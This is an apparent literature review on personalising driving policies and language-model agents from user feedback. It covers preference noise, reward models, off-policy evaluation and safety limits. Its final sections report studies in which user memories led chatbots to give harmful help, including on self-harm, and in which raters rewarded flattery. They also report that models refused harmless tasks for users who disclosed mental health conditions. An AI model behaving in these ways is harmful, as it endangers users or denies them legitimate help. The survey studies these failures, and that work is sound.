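A driving log records how someone drives, which may not be how they like to be driven. In a simulator study, *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (2018), people preferred a more defensive style than their own. Over 80 per cent chose the style they thought was theirs, but many of them had misidentified it. Florida Atlantic University's *Do Passengers Want Self-Driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?* similarly reports that most people want a less aggressive version of their own driving, while those who trust the technology expect a closer match.

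*Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024) examined how people want a car to position itself in its lane. Only some participants preferred their own style, and most liked a passive style that adapted to oncoming traffic. Only 47 per cent clearly noticed differences between the styles, which suggests that some preferences are too weak to be worth fitting.

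However, Delmas, Camps and Lemercier (2023), in *Should my automated car drive as I do?*, say earlier studies agree that a car that mimics its driver improves comfort and other aspects of the experience. The disagreement may partly reflect how much people trust the car, but either way a driving log is a risky substitute for feedback. Corrections people make while the car is driving seem better because they concern the experience of being driven.

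### Personalised driving policies

Much of the research retrains the policy. *Learning Personalized Driving Styles via Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), for example, collects a dataset for each style and uses it to retrain the planner. Dong and colleagues retrain only the part of a diffusion planner that outputs the trajectory, using one driver's recorded drives, and freeze the rest. A small separate network converts each planned trajectory into the ten style measures, and training brings these closer to the driver's own.

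The average similarity between car and driver rose from 0.665 to 0.680. The average between two different people was 0.681, so the personalised car resembled its driver roughly as much as a stranger would, though the two figures may not cover the same drives. In a study with 50 participants, the personalised version still won 76 per cent of the votes on one route and 72 per cent on another. However, its overall driving score had also risen, from 58.2 to 70.1, so participants may have preferred it because it drove better. The success rate on these routes hardly changed, falling from 98.9 to 98.4 per cent. On a harder benchmark it rose from 13.3 to 15.5 per cent, but the car still failed most of the tests, so this result is weak evidence about whether personalisation would preserve the skill of a competent car.

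Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Drive My Way*, train one driving model for everybody and give it a vector that describes the user. Thirty people filled in a questionnaire about their background, driving history and usual reasons for driving, then drove 20 scenarios in a simulator. One network turns the questionnaire into a vector, another does the same for the driving, and they are trained to produce matching vectors for the same person. The driving model is then trained with reinforcement learning to follow the questionnaire vector, along with requests such as "I'm in a rush".

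After this training, a new user only has to fill in the questionnaire, and no weights change. The researchers clustered drivers by their logs and checked whether the car's drives fell into the right cluster. For each of two drivers absent from the training data, the score was 0.83, or 10 of 12 test routes, and ten evaluators rated the resemblance at about 8 out of 10. The cluster scores show that the car matched the type of driver, but not necessarily the individual, since a cluster can contain several people. The questionnaire also doesn't provide feedback on behaviour, and because it includes demographic questions, the car might treat two people differently because of their age rather than their taste.

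Instructions changed the driving more visibly. When they changed from conservative to aggressive, average speed rose from 6.2 to 7.7 metres per second, headway shrank from 30.1 to 26.4 metres, and the success rate fell from 71.6 to 67.4 per cent.

Like Q-Guided Flow, *Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance* (Zheng, Liang et al., 2025) leaves the trained planner unchanged and guides its sampling. The guidance comes from hand-written penalties for missing a target speed, exceeding comfort limits, getting too close to other vehicles or leaving the road.

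In simulation, the car closely matched target speeds between 10 and 14 metres per second, but the researchers had hidden the speed limits from the planner so that the limits wouldn't influence it. In another example, the collision penalty alone made the car swerve off the road to avoid a vehicle approaching from behind. Adding the penalty for leaving the road fixed this. These are individual cases without average comfort or safety figures. A preference model fitted to a passenger's comparisons could replace the target-speed penalty, but Zheng and colleagues collected no user feedback.

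### Tests with people in the car

In *On-Board Vision-Language Models for Personalized Autonomous Vehicle Motion Control*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested a real car on a track with seven participants. A vision-language model receives a camera image, a spoken request and the most relevant entries from that user's memory, which stores earlier requests and the user's comments after each trip. The model returns six settings for conventional controllers, which then steer and accelerate. The researchers fine-tuned the model once for everyone, so only the memory differs between users. The model takes about two seconds to respond, which would be too slow for steering the car directly.

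Participants took over less often with the personalised system than with fixed settings. The published percentages are consistent with 7 takeovers in 105 trips for the personalised system and 24 in 105 for the fixed one. However, the fixed system ignored requests, so some people probably took over because the car hadn't done what they asked. A smaller test with three participants is more informative about the memory. Its percentages are consistent with 3 takeovers in 45 trips with the memory, 11 in 45 without it and 20 in 45 with fixed settings.

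The comfort and safety results were less consistent. Average forward jerk fell slightly during acceleration and left turns but rose from 3.14 to 3.35 m/s³ during lane changes. Time to collision in lane changes fell from 2.44 to 2.15 seconds, which is still above the study's critical threshold of 1.5 seconds. The system can also accommodate only a limited range of preferences, because a separate planner chooses the path and the six settings only affect how the car follows it.

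In *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026), Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, most of them at Porsche, adapted a speed-control function to learn from drivers' pedal presses and changes of set speed. The function already slows for bends and speed limits. Drivers tend to correct it at particular places, such as one bend on a commute, so the adapted function stores a new speed for each of these places.

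People react late, so the program starts the change earlier than the driver did. A correction between 100 and 140 metres along the road, for example, affects the speed from 80 metres onwards. People also overreact, so the program averages the old speed with the driver's. If the car takes a bend at 60 km/h and the driver pushes it to 70, the next drive uses about 65. If the driver pushes it to 70 again, the following drive uses about 67.5. The program copies changes to the set speed without averaging.

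In a moving simulator, 43 people used both the ordinary version and the adaptive one. Satisfaction with the speed rose from 3.06 with the ordinary version to 4.14 out of 5 with the adaptive one. The share of driving time with any correction active fell from 54.7 to 23.0 per cent, but this is partly because the count ignored set speeds that the adaptive version had already learned. Pedal corrections, a cleaner comparison, fell from 22.3 to 12.0 per cent. Everyone used the adaptive version second, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

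### Which systems meet both conditions

| System | Do weights change for a new user? | What the user supplies | Where tested | Frozen policy and offline feedback? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Yes, in the output part | Recorded drives | Simulator | No, retrains |
| Wang and colleagues | No | Questionnaire and requests | Simulator | No feedback on behaviour |
| Zheng and colleagues | No | Nothing | Simulator | No user feedback |
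| Cui and colleagues | No | Requests, and comments after trips | Real car on a track | Nearly |
| Schwager and colleagues | No, only stored speeds | Corrections while driving | Moving simulator | For the first update |

Cui and colleagues come closest to offline personalisation with a trained model. Their system keeps learning as its memory grows, but a developer could fill the memory from past trips and then stop adding to it. The function that Schwager and colleagues adapted calculates speeds from a map, so it isn't a pretrained policy in the usual sense. Its first update used only corrections recorded with the unadapted version and significantly reduced the corrections passengers made. Later updates used drives with the adapted function, which makes them online learning. The highway simulation used both a pretrained policy and offline feedback, but the feedback came from a counting rule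 instead of a human passenger.

### Profiles on sale

Cars on sale usually offer a few preset modes, such as "sport", "comfort" and "eco". Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which requires human supervision, has speed profiles that also affect lane changes. In October 2025 Tesla added the Sloth and Mad Max profiles. Sloth accelerates gently and stays in its lane. Mad Max has "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than the existing Hurry profile, according to the release note quoted in SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention*.

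Some drivers soon posted that cars in this mode could exceed speed limits. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, said it was seeking information from Tesla (Claims Journal, 2025). It added that "the human behind the wheel is fully responsible for driving the vehicle". Earlier that month, it had opened an investigation into FSD that covered 2.9 million vehicles.

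The official letter in that investigation, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), concerns red lights, driving on the wrong side of the road, improper lane use and railway crossings. It cites 62 complaints and does not mention speed profiles or list speeding as part of the alleged defect. For each incident, NHTSA asked Tesla for the software version, location and dozens of other details, but not for the selected profile. Unless Tesla volunteers that information, the answers may not show whether violations are more common in the aggressive modes. The letter requests evidence and does not rule on whether any profile is safe.

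NHTSA's point about the responsible driver is also harder to apply to a passenger in a driverless taxi. Lambert (2026) reported in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* that in October 2026 the agency was reviewing a petition accusing Tesla's Robotaxis of speeding in school zones. The petition concerns the taxis' ordinary behaviour, not a style that a passenger picked.

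A profile also depends on what the car perceives. *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists* (Landymore, 2026) describes tests by a Belgian road-safety group in which FSD displayed the wrong speed limit in 90 per cent of the 30 km/h zones. Any profile that sets its speed relative to the limit would then be using the wrong limit.

A manufacturer that offers five driving profiles can run each one through the same tests before selling the car, and the driver can switch back if one feels wrong. A behaviour fitted to each user can match preferences that no profile offers, such as a slower approach to one particular bend, but it may not exist to be tested until the user has the car. *Drive As You Like* (2025) compromises by having a language model interpret the passenger's request and pick one of several trained driving strategies. The developer can test every strategy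 in advance, though the language model may still pick the wrong one.

### Why one safety case does not cover every version

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Evidence from one driving policy doesn't automatically apply to a version that follows other cars more closely or overtakes more often.

Testing each version separately soon becomes impractical. If serious crashes happen at a rate r per mile, the chance of driving N miles without one is e^(−rN), which falls to 5 per cent when rN is about 3. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one per million miles therefore takes about three million miles without a serious crash. Five profiles tested separately would need about 15 million miles. A user who drives 10,000 miles a year would need about 300 years to validate a personal version.

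Developers therefore have to share evidence between versions, for example by testing the limits of an allowed range and arguing that everything inside it is safe. Results from *Drive My Way* show how this could go wrong. In emergency-braking tests, an aggressive instruction lowered the driving score by one or two points for three of the four users reported. For the fourth, the score fell from 95.1 to 84.0. One bad run could explain this larger drop, since each type of scenario had only three test routes. But a developer who tested user vectors and instructions separately would miss any problem that arises only when they are combined.

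Recorded traffic is also a poor test of a new driving style, because real drivers respond to what the car does. On one benchmark, the unguided planner of Zheng and colleagues scored 89.9 when the surrounding vehicles followed a fixed script and 82.8 when they reacted. A car that overtakes more often would depend even more on those reactions, so its developer needs to test it in simulations where the traffic responds, and then on the road.

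It would help to exclude some safety margins from personalisation. In *Drive My Way*, an aggressive instruction also lowers the time to collision that the training reward treats as safe, so the margin varies with the request. A developer could instead set one minimum for all users and let them choose only larger margins. The developer would then have to show in the safety case that a separate check enforces the minimum in every personalised version, which is easier than showing that every version has learned to keep to it.

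A car that keeps learning needs such limits even more, because nobody can review a new speed profile after every drive. For Schwager and colleagues' system, the limits would have to include a maximum speed for each stretch of road, since the adapted function could exceed both the legal limit and the set speed shown on its display.

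## Wrong labels, changing preferences and checks before use

People often contradict themselves when they repeat a comparison. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people chose between chatbot replies to questions they had asked before. Three days later, ten of them repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same reply 68 per cent of the time. Agreement was 74 per cent when they had first called a reply much better and 59 per cent when they had called it slightly better, though with so few comparisons the difference could be due to chance.

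We can estimate an error rate from this agreement with a simple model. If someone has a settled preference and each answer misreports it with probability e, two answers agree with probability (1 − e)² + e². Setting this to 0.68 gives e = 0.2, so one answer in five would be wrong. This estimate ignores ties, which may explain some of the disagreement. With that error rate, even a perfect preference model would predict only 80 per cent of the person's answers. Researchers report accuracies of 60 to 70 per cent for real chatbot users, which look better against that ceiling than against 100 per cent.

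### Why answers vary

Robot videos are hard to compare because people have to notice small differences. *FARPLS* (2024) reports a preliminary study of 12 people, which suggested that they missed subtle details and that long sessions tired them and made their labels worse. In a later study, 42 people each compared 105 pairs of robot movements. Those whose interface helped them notice details and monitored their consistency answered more consistently than those with a conventional interface.

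The order of the questions can also affect the answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that people become more accurate as they get used to a task and less reliable as they tire, so the first few answers and the last few may both be poor. Developers can shuffle the pairs and vary which recording comes first, so that a habit of picking the first recording adds random noise instead of favouring one kind of behaviour.

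Some answers may not reflect any preference at all. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) cite decades of research in which people gave opinions on questions they had never considered, or chose differently depending on whether they were told of a 90 per cent survival rate or a 10 per cent mortality rate. The paper also reports that removing the most inconsistent raters from existing datasets reversed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts, and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The inconsistent raters' errors did not cancel out, so collecting more answers of the same kind would not have fixed the result.

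### How one wrong label changes behaviour

Suppose a passenger compares ten pairs of drives that differ only by one unit of time in the third lane, and picks the drive with more third-lane time in eight of them. The fitted Bradley–Terry weight is ln(8/2), or 1.39. Recording one of those eight answers the wrong way round would lower the weight by 39 per cent, to ln(7/3), or 0.85.

This error affects the car's behaviour through the exponential formula. With β = 1 and a frozen policy that moves right with probability 0.2, a weight of 1.39 raises that probability to 0.50, but a weight of 0.85 raises it only to 0.37. An error in the other direction, with nine answers for the third lane, would raise it to 0.69.

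Reranking is less sensitive because, with a single feature, the order of the candidates stays the same until the weight changes sign. But with two features, one label can change which candidate ranks first. Suppose smoothness has a weight of 1.0 and a car must choose between an extra unit of third-lane time and an extra unit of smoothness. It picks the third lane if the weight on third-lane time is 1.39, and the smoother drive if that weight is 0.85.

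With enough answers, purely random errors make a user look more indifferent than they are. If the passenger's true answers favour the third lane 95 per cent of the time and one in five is recorded wrongly, the data will show 77 per cent. The weight drops from 2.94 to 1.21 but keeps its sign, so the car stays closer to its original behaviour. A developer who has estimated the error rate from repeated questions can correct for this by fitting

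P = e + (1 − 2e) · σ(score A − score B).

Systematic errors are more serious because they can push the weight in the wrong direction. Noise can also do more harm in a flexible preference model, which may fit the individual errors. For example, when Tang and colleagues randomly reversed labels, guidance no longer improved their robot's success rate.

### When the user vector carries no information

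A system can also collect good feedback and then ignore it. Variational preference learning (VPL), which Sriyash Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses one network to convert a user's comparisons into a bell curve over possible latent vectors z. A second network scores replies using both the text and a vector drawn from that curve. Training reduces

−ln P(user's choices | z) + β · KL(q(z | user's answers) ‖ standard bell curve),

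where q is the user's curve and β sets the strength of the penalty.

The penalty is zero if every user gets the same standard curve. The scoring network already receives the whole prompt and reply, so it can predict many choices without information about the user. When the answers are few or noisy, ignoring z may be the easiest way to reduce the loss. This failure, called *posterior collapse*, leaves one reward model for everybody. It is easy to miss because the system still accepts each user's answers and returns a vector.

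*Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) measured the collapse by counting active units, the numbers in z that vary noticeably between users. Each simulated user judged replies by one quality, such as honesty or helpfulness. The table shows results from a language model with 8 billion parameters.

| Reward model | Two user types: accuracy | Active units | Four user types: accuracy | Active units |
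|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for everyone | 62.6% | – | 57.4% | – |
| VPL | 62.7% | 91% | 57.1% | 0% |
| Swap-guided | 63.7% | 97% | 62.2% | 96% |

With four types of user, VPL collapsed at all three penalty strengths tested. With two types, most of the units were active, but accuracy was almost the same as the shared model's. A vector can therefore vary between users without improving predictions, so a developer has to check both variation and accuracy.

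The repair came from an experiment in which Kim and Kim reversed all of a user's choices to create an imaginary opposite user. In a working model, this flipped the sign of the curve's mean, μ, and left its variance unchanged. In a collapsed model, neither changed. Swap-guided preference learning trains the first network to show the working pattern by adding the loss

½ [1 + cos(μ, μ_swap)] + η · ½ [1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ_swap)],

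where ℓ is the logarithm of the variance and η balances the two terms. If a user's mean is (1, −2) and the opposite user's is (−1, 2), the cosine is −1 and the first term is zero. If both users get (1, −2), the term is 1, its maximum.

The method also reshapes the bell curve into a more flexible distribution and reduces the vector's influence on the score when evidence about a user is uncertain. Training took less than 2 per cent more computing time than VPL. The gain of about five points with four user types is substantial, but GPT-4's scores determined every choice, so the experiment doesn't show that real people differ in ways the vector could capture.

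Developers can use the reversal to test other personalised models offline. If reversing a user's answers does not change the predictions, the model is not using those answers.

### Keeping track of uncertainty

In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) found that VPL was less accurate than a single shared reward model on every dataset they tried. Their alternative, Variational Reward Factorization (VRF), keeps the personal weights of reward factorisation but derives them from a distribution over each user's preferences.

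A network turns each comparison into a Gaussian. The program then multiplies these Gaussians together, as in the product of two Gaussian policies but without α, so narrower ones have more influence on the result.

For example, suppose two clear comparisons put a user at 1.0 and 1.2 on a scale, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, and an ambiguous one puts the user at −1.0 with a standard deviation of 2. The combined mean is 1.04, whereas a plain average would be 0.4. The program then compares the user's curve with a set of shared curves, each representing a style of reply, and gives the closest styles the most weight.

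Multiplying the curves makes the estimate look more certain even when the user's answers contradict each other. For example, two confident comparisons at 1 and −1, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, combine into a mean of 0 with a standard deviation of 0.35. The contradiction may still show up at the next stage, because a mean between several styles spreads the weight across them.

VRF uses that spread to moderate its predictions. Let m be the weighted average of how much each style favours the first reply over the second, and let v be the weighted variance. The predicted probability that the user picks the first reply is

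P = σ(m / √(1 + πv/8)).

If one style with weight 0.75 favours the first reply by 3 points and another with weight 0.25 favours the second by 1 point, the mean m is 2 and the variance v is 3. The probability is then 0.79. It would be 0.88 if the program ignored the variance.

For simulated users with very diverse tastes who were absent from training, VRF predicted 95.1 per cent of choices, against 90.5 per cent for the shared reward model. For new users in PRISM, the figures were 61.6 and 60.2 per cent. VRF's probabilities were also better calibrated on PRISM, where the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies fell from 0.084 to 0.027. On one of the two summarisation datasets, the gap grew slightly, from 0.116 to 0.122.

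### Returning to the frozen policy when in doubt

An agent could use uncertainty to decide when to keep its original behaviour, but VRF's correction isn't enough for this by itself. The correction divides m by a positive number, which never changes m's sign, so the same reply still ranks higher however uncertain the model is.

A simple rule is to move each fitted weight two standard errors towards zero, and to set it to zero if that would change its sign. In the lane example, the standard error after n comparisons is 1/√(n × 0.8 × 0.2), or 0.79 for ten. Two standard errors are more than the fitted weight of 1.39, so the car keeps its original 0.2 probability of moving right. If the passenger keeps choosing the third lane 80 per cent of the time, the probability rises to 0.31 after 40 comparisons and 0.38 after 100. With one standard error instead of two, it would reach 0.31 after the first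 ten comparisons. The developer must decide whether ignoring a real preference for a while is worse than acting on a mistaken one.

The equivalent for reranking is to generate one ordinary output along with the candidates and replace it only if another candidate's lead over it is large compared with the uncertainty in that lead.

### Situations missing from the recordings

These rules protect the user only if the preference model's uncertainty estimates are reliable, and a model may assign high confidence to a wrong prediction in a situation missing from its training data. For example, if every recorded drive in the third lane happened in light traffic, a passenger who likes light traffic will appear to like the third lane. The error will stay hidden until the car drives in the third lane in heavy traffic.

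*Learning Preferences Without Interaction for Cooperative AI* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2025) studies this mismatch in Overcooked, a video game in which players cook together. People gave a small amount of feedback on recorded behaviour but didn't take part while the agent was learning, so its learning could lead it into situations the human data didn't cover. The method alternates between learning from the preference data and restoring the agent's ability to handle other situations. Ma and colleagues report strong results across a range of preferences and cooperative scenarios.

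A frozen agent can't use this method, because both stages train the policy. It also needs the second stage less, since preference learning can't erase skills from weights that don't change. But the same mismatch remains, because the preference model still has to score unfamiliar situations. *Online Policy Learning from Offline Preferences* (2024) similarly warns that a reward model fitted to recordings may generalise badly when the agent's behaviour doesn't overlap with the recorded behaviour.

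Data from other users can fill some of the gaps. *Offline Preference Learning with Clustering and Active Data-Augmentation* proves that pooling recordings from people with similar preferences improves coverage. It also proposes collecting a few extra samples where the data is weakest, but the strict ban on new data would rule this out. If neither option is available, a developer could measure how closely each new situation resembles the recorded ones and reduce the preference model's influence when the resemblance is poor.

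### When preferences change

A model can also go wrong because the user's preferences have changed. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a language-model agent that keeps written notes about each user. The agent did simulated household and office tasks for 40 users and shopped for another 20. Language models played the users, and the purchases were judged by fixed rules.

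In the first phase, the agent started with no notes and learned each user's preferences from feedback. The second phase tested it on new tasks without feedback. In the third, every user's preferences changed, for example from Coke to Sprite, and the agent could learn again. The fourth phase tested it on the changed preferences, again without feedback. The table shows success rates in the two test phases.

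| Feedback while learning | Household: before change | Household: after change | Shopping: before change | Shopping: after change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, and no notes | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Questions before acting | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Corrections after acting | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Both | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

Asking first worked well for new users, because the agent asked when its notes had no answer. But once it noted that a user liked Coke, a request for their favourite drink no longer seemed ambiguous, so it kept bringing Coke without asking, even after the user's preference changed. In the household tasks, the agent did worse with outdated notes than with no notes. Corrections solved this because they came after the mistake, whether or not the agent had been in doubt.

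Asking did less badly in shopping, where success after the change was twice as high as without notes. Each purchase depended on several product features, so the notes probably still had gaps that prompted useful questions.

Liang and colleagues also prove that if preferences change K times over T tasks, an agent that never receives corrections can make mistakes in proportion to T. An agent that updates correctly after its first mistake following each change makes at most about K mistakes. With three changes in 1,000 tasks, the agent that updates could make about three mistakes, while the one without corrections could make hundreds.

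The proof assumes that every correction is accurate. Real people sometimes make mistakes, so updating after a single correction is riskier with them. Suppose that one answer in five is wrong and that there is a 5 per cent chance that a user's preference has changed. After one answer that contradicts the old preference, the chance of a change is only 17 per cent. It rises to 46 per cent after two such answers and 77 per cent after three. An explicit statement such as "I prefer Sprite now" is much stronger evidence and could justify an immediate update.

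A purely offline method receives no corrections after deployment, so it can't detect a change in preferences. The developer could instead let old feedback fade. If each comparison counts half as much after every six months, and a penalty of w²/2 pulls the lane weight w towards zero, the passenger's ten comparisons give a lane weight of 0.90 at first, 0.46 after a year and 0.16 after two. The car gradually returns to its original behaviour unless she gives new feedback. However, preferences that haven't changed fade too.

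Alternatively, the developer can record when users override the agent and refit the model every few months. Each refit uses only recorded data, but repeated refits amount to slow online learning. This seems a reasonable compromise for any agent that people will use for years.

### Estimating performance from old recordings

Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new policy would perform using recordings of an old one. The basic method, importance weighting, counts each recorded trajectory according to how much more or less often the new policy would have produced it:

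V = (1/n) · Σ_i R_i · Π_t [π_new(a_t | s_t) / π_old(a_t | s_t)].

R_i is the score of trajectory i, and the product runs over its steps. The score should measure something other than the fitted preference, such as task success or collisions, since a policy built using a preference model would naturally score well under that model.

On average, this estimate is correct if the recordings represent the situations the agent will meet and the old policy sometimes took each action the new one might take. However, its variance can be high. Suppose the old policy moves right with probability 0.2 at every step and the new one does so with probability 0.5. Each recorded move to the right multiplies the weight by 2.5, and every other step multiplies it by 0.625. A typical 50-step drive, with ten moves to the right, has a weight of about 0.00007. A drive with 25 moves to the right would have a weight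 of about 70,000, but probably none of 2,000 recorded drives would contain that many.

The average squared weight shows how much information the recorded drives provide about the new policy. Here it is 1.5625 per step, or about five billion over 50 steps, so even 2,000 drives provide practically no information. If the new policy moves right with probability 0.25 instead, the average squared weight over the drive is only 2.2, and the 2,000 drives provide as much information as roughly 920 drives recorded with the new policy. A KL budget, as in Hossain and colleagues' work, therefore also helps keep off-policy evaluation usable.

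An agent that always takes its top-rated action, like the highway agent, is especially hard to evaluate this way, because one recorded action that differs from the new policy's choice reduces the whole drive's weight to zero. Replacing the weights with a learned value function avoids this problem, but such functions can be badly wrong, as with Hossain and colleagues' walking robot.

A developer may also want a guarantee as well as an estimate. If the weighted scores lie between 0 and b, Hoeffding's inequality states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true average is at least

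V − b · √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

With 2,000 trajectories and 95 per cent confidence, the margin is 0.027b. Reranking five candidates makes any output at most five times as likely, so for a single decision scored from 0 to 1, b is 5 and the margin is 0.14. For five steps of the policy that moves right half the time, b can reach 98 and the margin can reach 2.7, which is too large to be useful for a score that can't exceed 1.

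The developer can reduce the margin by capping the weights. With a cap of 10, the margin is 0.27. When scores can't be negative, capping can only lower the estimate, so the bound remains valid. The agent could then switch to the personalised policy only if the lower bound is acceptably close to the frozen policy's score. The personalised policy will usually fail this test when tasks are long or its behaviour differs greatly from the frozen policy's, even if it is good, because the recordings don't provide enough evidence that it is.

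### Checking the preference model

Testing the preference model on held-out comparisons takes less effort, but it doesn't test the agent. The developer sets aside some of a user's answers, fits the model to the rest, and counts how many of the held-out answers it predicts. As with chatbots, the model should predict more of these answers than a model shared across users does.

The test is weak for a single user. If the model gets 14 of 20 held-out answers right, its true accuracy could plausibly be between 48 and 85 per cent. Pooling results from many users can show that a method works on average, but not that it works for a particular person.

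The developer can hold out a user's latest answers to test whether older feedback still predicts what they want, or hold out entire people, as in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, to test whether what the model learned from others applies to someone new. Asking a few questions twice can help show whether a low score reflects the user's inconsistency or a fault in the model.

### What simulated users leave out

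Simulated users are easy to create and their true preferences are known, which makes them useful for finding faults such as posterior collapse. But they usually have stronger and more consistent preferences than people. VRF's lead over a shared model, for example, was 4.6 points for the most diverse simulated users and 1.4 points for the real people in PRISM.

Language models that stand in for users may also overvalue personalisation. The participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* compared replies that drew on their personal information with replies that didn't. Under ordinary instructions, they preferred the personalised reply 38.7 per cent of the time and the other reply 41.9 per cent. When the instructions told the chatbot to use personal information wherever possible, the figures were 34.6 and 49.3 per cent. Automatic judges given the same information chose the personalised replies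 substantially more often than the participants did. On the clearest preferences, a language-model judge agreed with the participants only 59.6 per cent of the time, while a model trained on other participants' choices agreed 72.8 per cent of the time.

The researchers picked pairs in which personal information made a large difference, so these figures don't describe everyday use. The results also varied by chatbot. Under ordinary instructions, participants preferred Claude's personalised replies by 48.1 to 36.5 per cent but rejected Gemini's by 59.5 to 30.7 per cent. Still, a developer who relied on an automatic judge could have approved personalisation that many of these people disliked.

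Simulations of changing preferences leave out other difficulties. In Liang and colleagues' tests, each user switched from one complete profile to another between phases, whereas a person's tastes may shift gradually or go back and forth. The simulated users also responded whenever the agent made a mistake. Real users may not mention a small mistake, and the agent would then keep its outdated notes even if it could learn from corrections.

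## Preferences that conflict with safety or with other people

An agent that closely follows a user's preferences will also follow some that it shouldn't. Preferences that conflict with safety or with other people come in four kinds, and each calls for a different response.

Some preferences endanger the user. Someone who has trouble swallowing may want a feeding robot to offer large mouthfuls. Adults often take risks with their own health, so warning a user who understands the risk may be better than refusing.

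Other preferences put the risk on somebody else. A passenger who likes her car to follow closely endangers the people in the car ahead, who never agreed to the risk. Warning the passenger doesn't protect them, so the developer needs to set a limit that she can't override.

People also have preferences they would reject on reflection. A writer may always pick the more flattering of two reviews, yet say they want honest criticism. The developer can ask which wish should count.

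In the remaining cases, the system inferred a preference the user never had. The passenger who seemed to like the third lane, for example, may only have liked light traffic. Better evidence would correct the error, and the conflict may then disappear.

### What comparisons leave out

Suppose a passenger picks the drive with the shorter following distance in eight of ten comparisons. The fitted weight on short distances is the same whether she enjoys the risk, hasn't noticed it or likes arriving sooner. The weight also contains no information about who might get hurt.

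Asking the passenger more questions can separate some of the cases. Pairs of drives that differ only in following distance would show whether she was responding to arrival time. Repeating a comparison after explaining the danger would show whether her preference changes. But neither test measures how dangerous the driving is. That requires crash data or separate judgements about safety. The passenger can provide some of those judgements, but the people in the car ahead can't be asked for theirs.

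In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined how much people reward flattery when they compare replies. In three large datasets, people preferred the more agreeable reply by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Much of this was harmless, because the user was right. But when the user had made an invalid moral or personal claim, people preferred the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote for whichever reply they like, and the less agreeable one by 2.3 points in Community Alignment, a dataset designed to study people's values. The datasets differ in other ways, but the contrast suggests that the wording and setting of a question affect whether people reward agreement or correction.

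### Whether a frozen policy stays safe

Because the weights are frozen, a developer can always remove the personal layer and recover the original agent, but the agent may still behave unsafely while the layer is in place.

Suppose a frozen driving policy stays in its lane with probability 0.6, moves into a wide gap with probability 0.3 and cuts into a tight gap with probability 0.1. An impatient passenger's preference model scores these actions 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the exponential formula raises the probability of cutting into the tight gap from 0.10 to 0.34. Staying within the frozen policy's support doesn't prevent this increase, because the support already includes that action. The original safety tests would have covered a car that cut into tight gaps about a third as often.

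The claim that the base model remains safe therefore applies to its weights, and the personalised agent's behaviour has to be tested separately. Most direct tests so far have been on language models.

### Refusals and accuracy in language models

In *Personalization Meets Safety*, Luo, Han and colleagues (2026) survey the risks of personalised language models and criticise the usual practice of testing safety as if it were the same for every user. The same advice about a medicine's dosage may suit one person and harm another. In one evaluation they cite, which covered seven sensitive domains, information about the user improved safety scores by 43.2 per cent.

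However, their survey also lists PS-Bench, a test in which information about the user made models less safe. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave chatbots the conversation histories of ten invented users, about ordinary matters such as hobbies, work and daily routines. Before answering each harmful request, the chatbot retrieved three memories from the user's history. The researchers also ran the same prompt without memories for comparison. An automatic judge counted the answers that gave harmful help.

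| Model | Harmful answers without memories | Harmful answers with memories, across five memory systems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5–29.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 23.1% | 26.8–29.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9–24.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0–22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4–30.9% |

For requests about self-harm, DeepSeek's rate rose from 1 per cent to between 20 and 40 per cent. The models' weights were identical in both conditions, so this is strong evidence that personalising a frozen model can make it less safe.

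Guo and colleagues call the cause intent legitimation, in which the chatbot wrongly infers an innocent purpose from true and harmless facts about the user. For example, a memory that someone enjoys hiking can make a dangerous question about fire look like a question about campfires. When the researchers added conversations on a single theme, such as money trouble, harmful answers increased mainly for requests related to that theme. Checking for this mistake before answering reduced the problem.

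The two results are compatible because they measure different effects of giving a model information about the user. This information can help the model give safer advice to someone vulnerable, but it can also make a harmful request seem reasonable.

Facts about a user that suggest vulnerability can make models more cautious. In *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026), agents received a short biography of the user, with or without a mention of a mental health condition. Most models then refused harmful tasks more often, but several also refused harmless tasks more often. People who disclose a condition could therefore get less help with ordinary work. When the prompts included attempts to bypass the models' safeguards, the personal information didn't reliably restore refusals.

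Telling a model who the user is can also change its accuracy. *Exploring Safety-Utility Trade-Offs in Personalized Language Models* (2024) measured this effect on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Adding any identity made GPT-3.5 less accurate and GPT-4o more accurate, so the direction of the effect varied even between models from one company.

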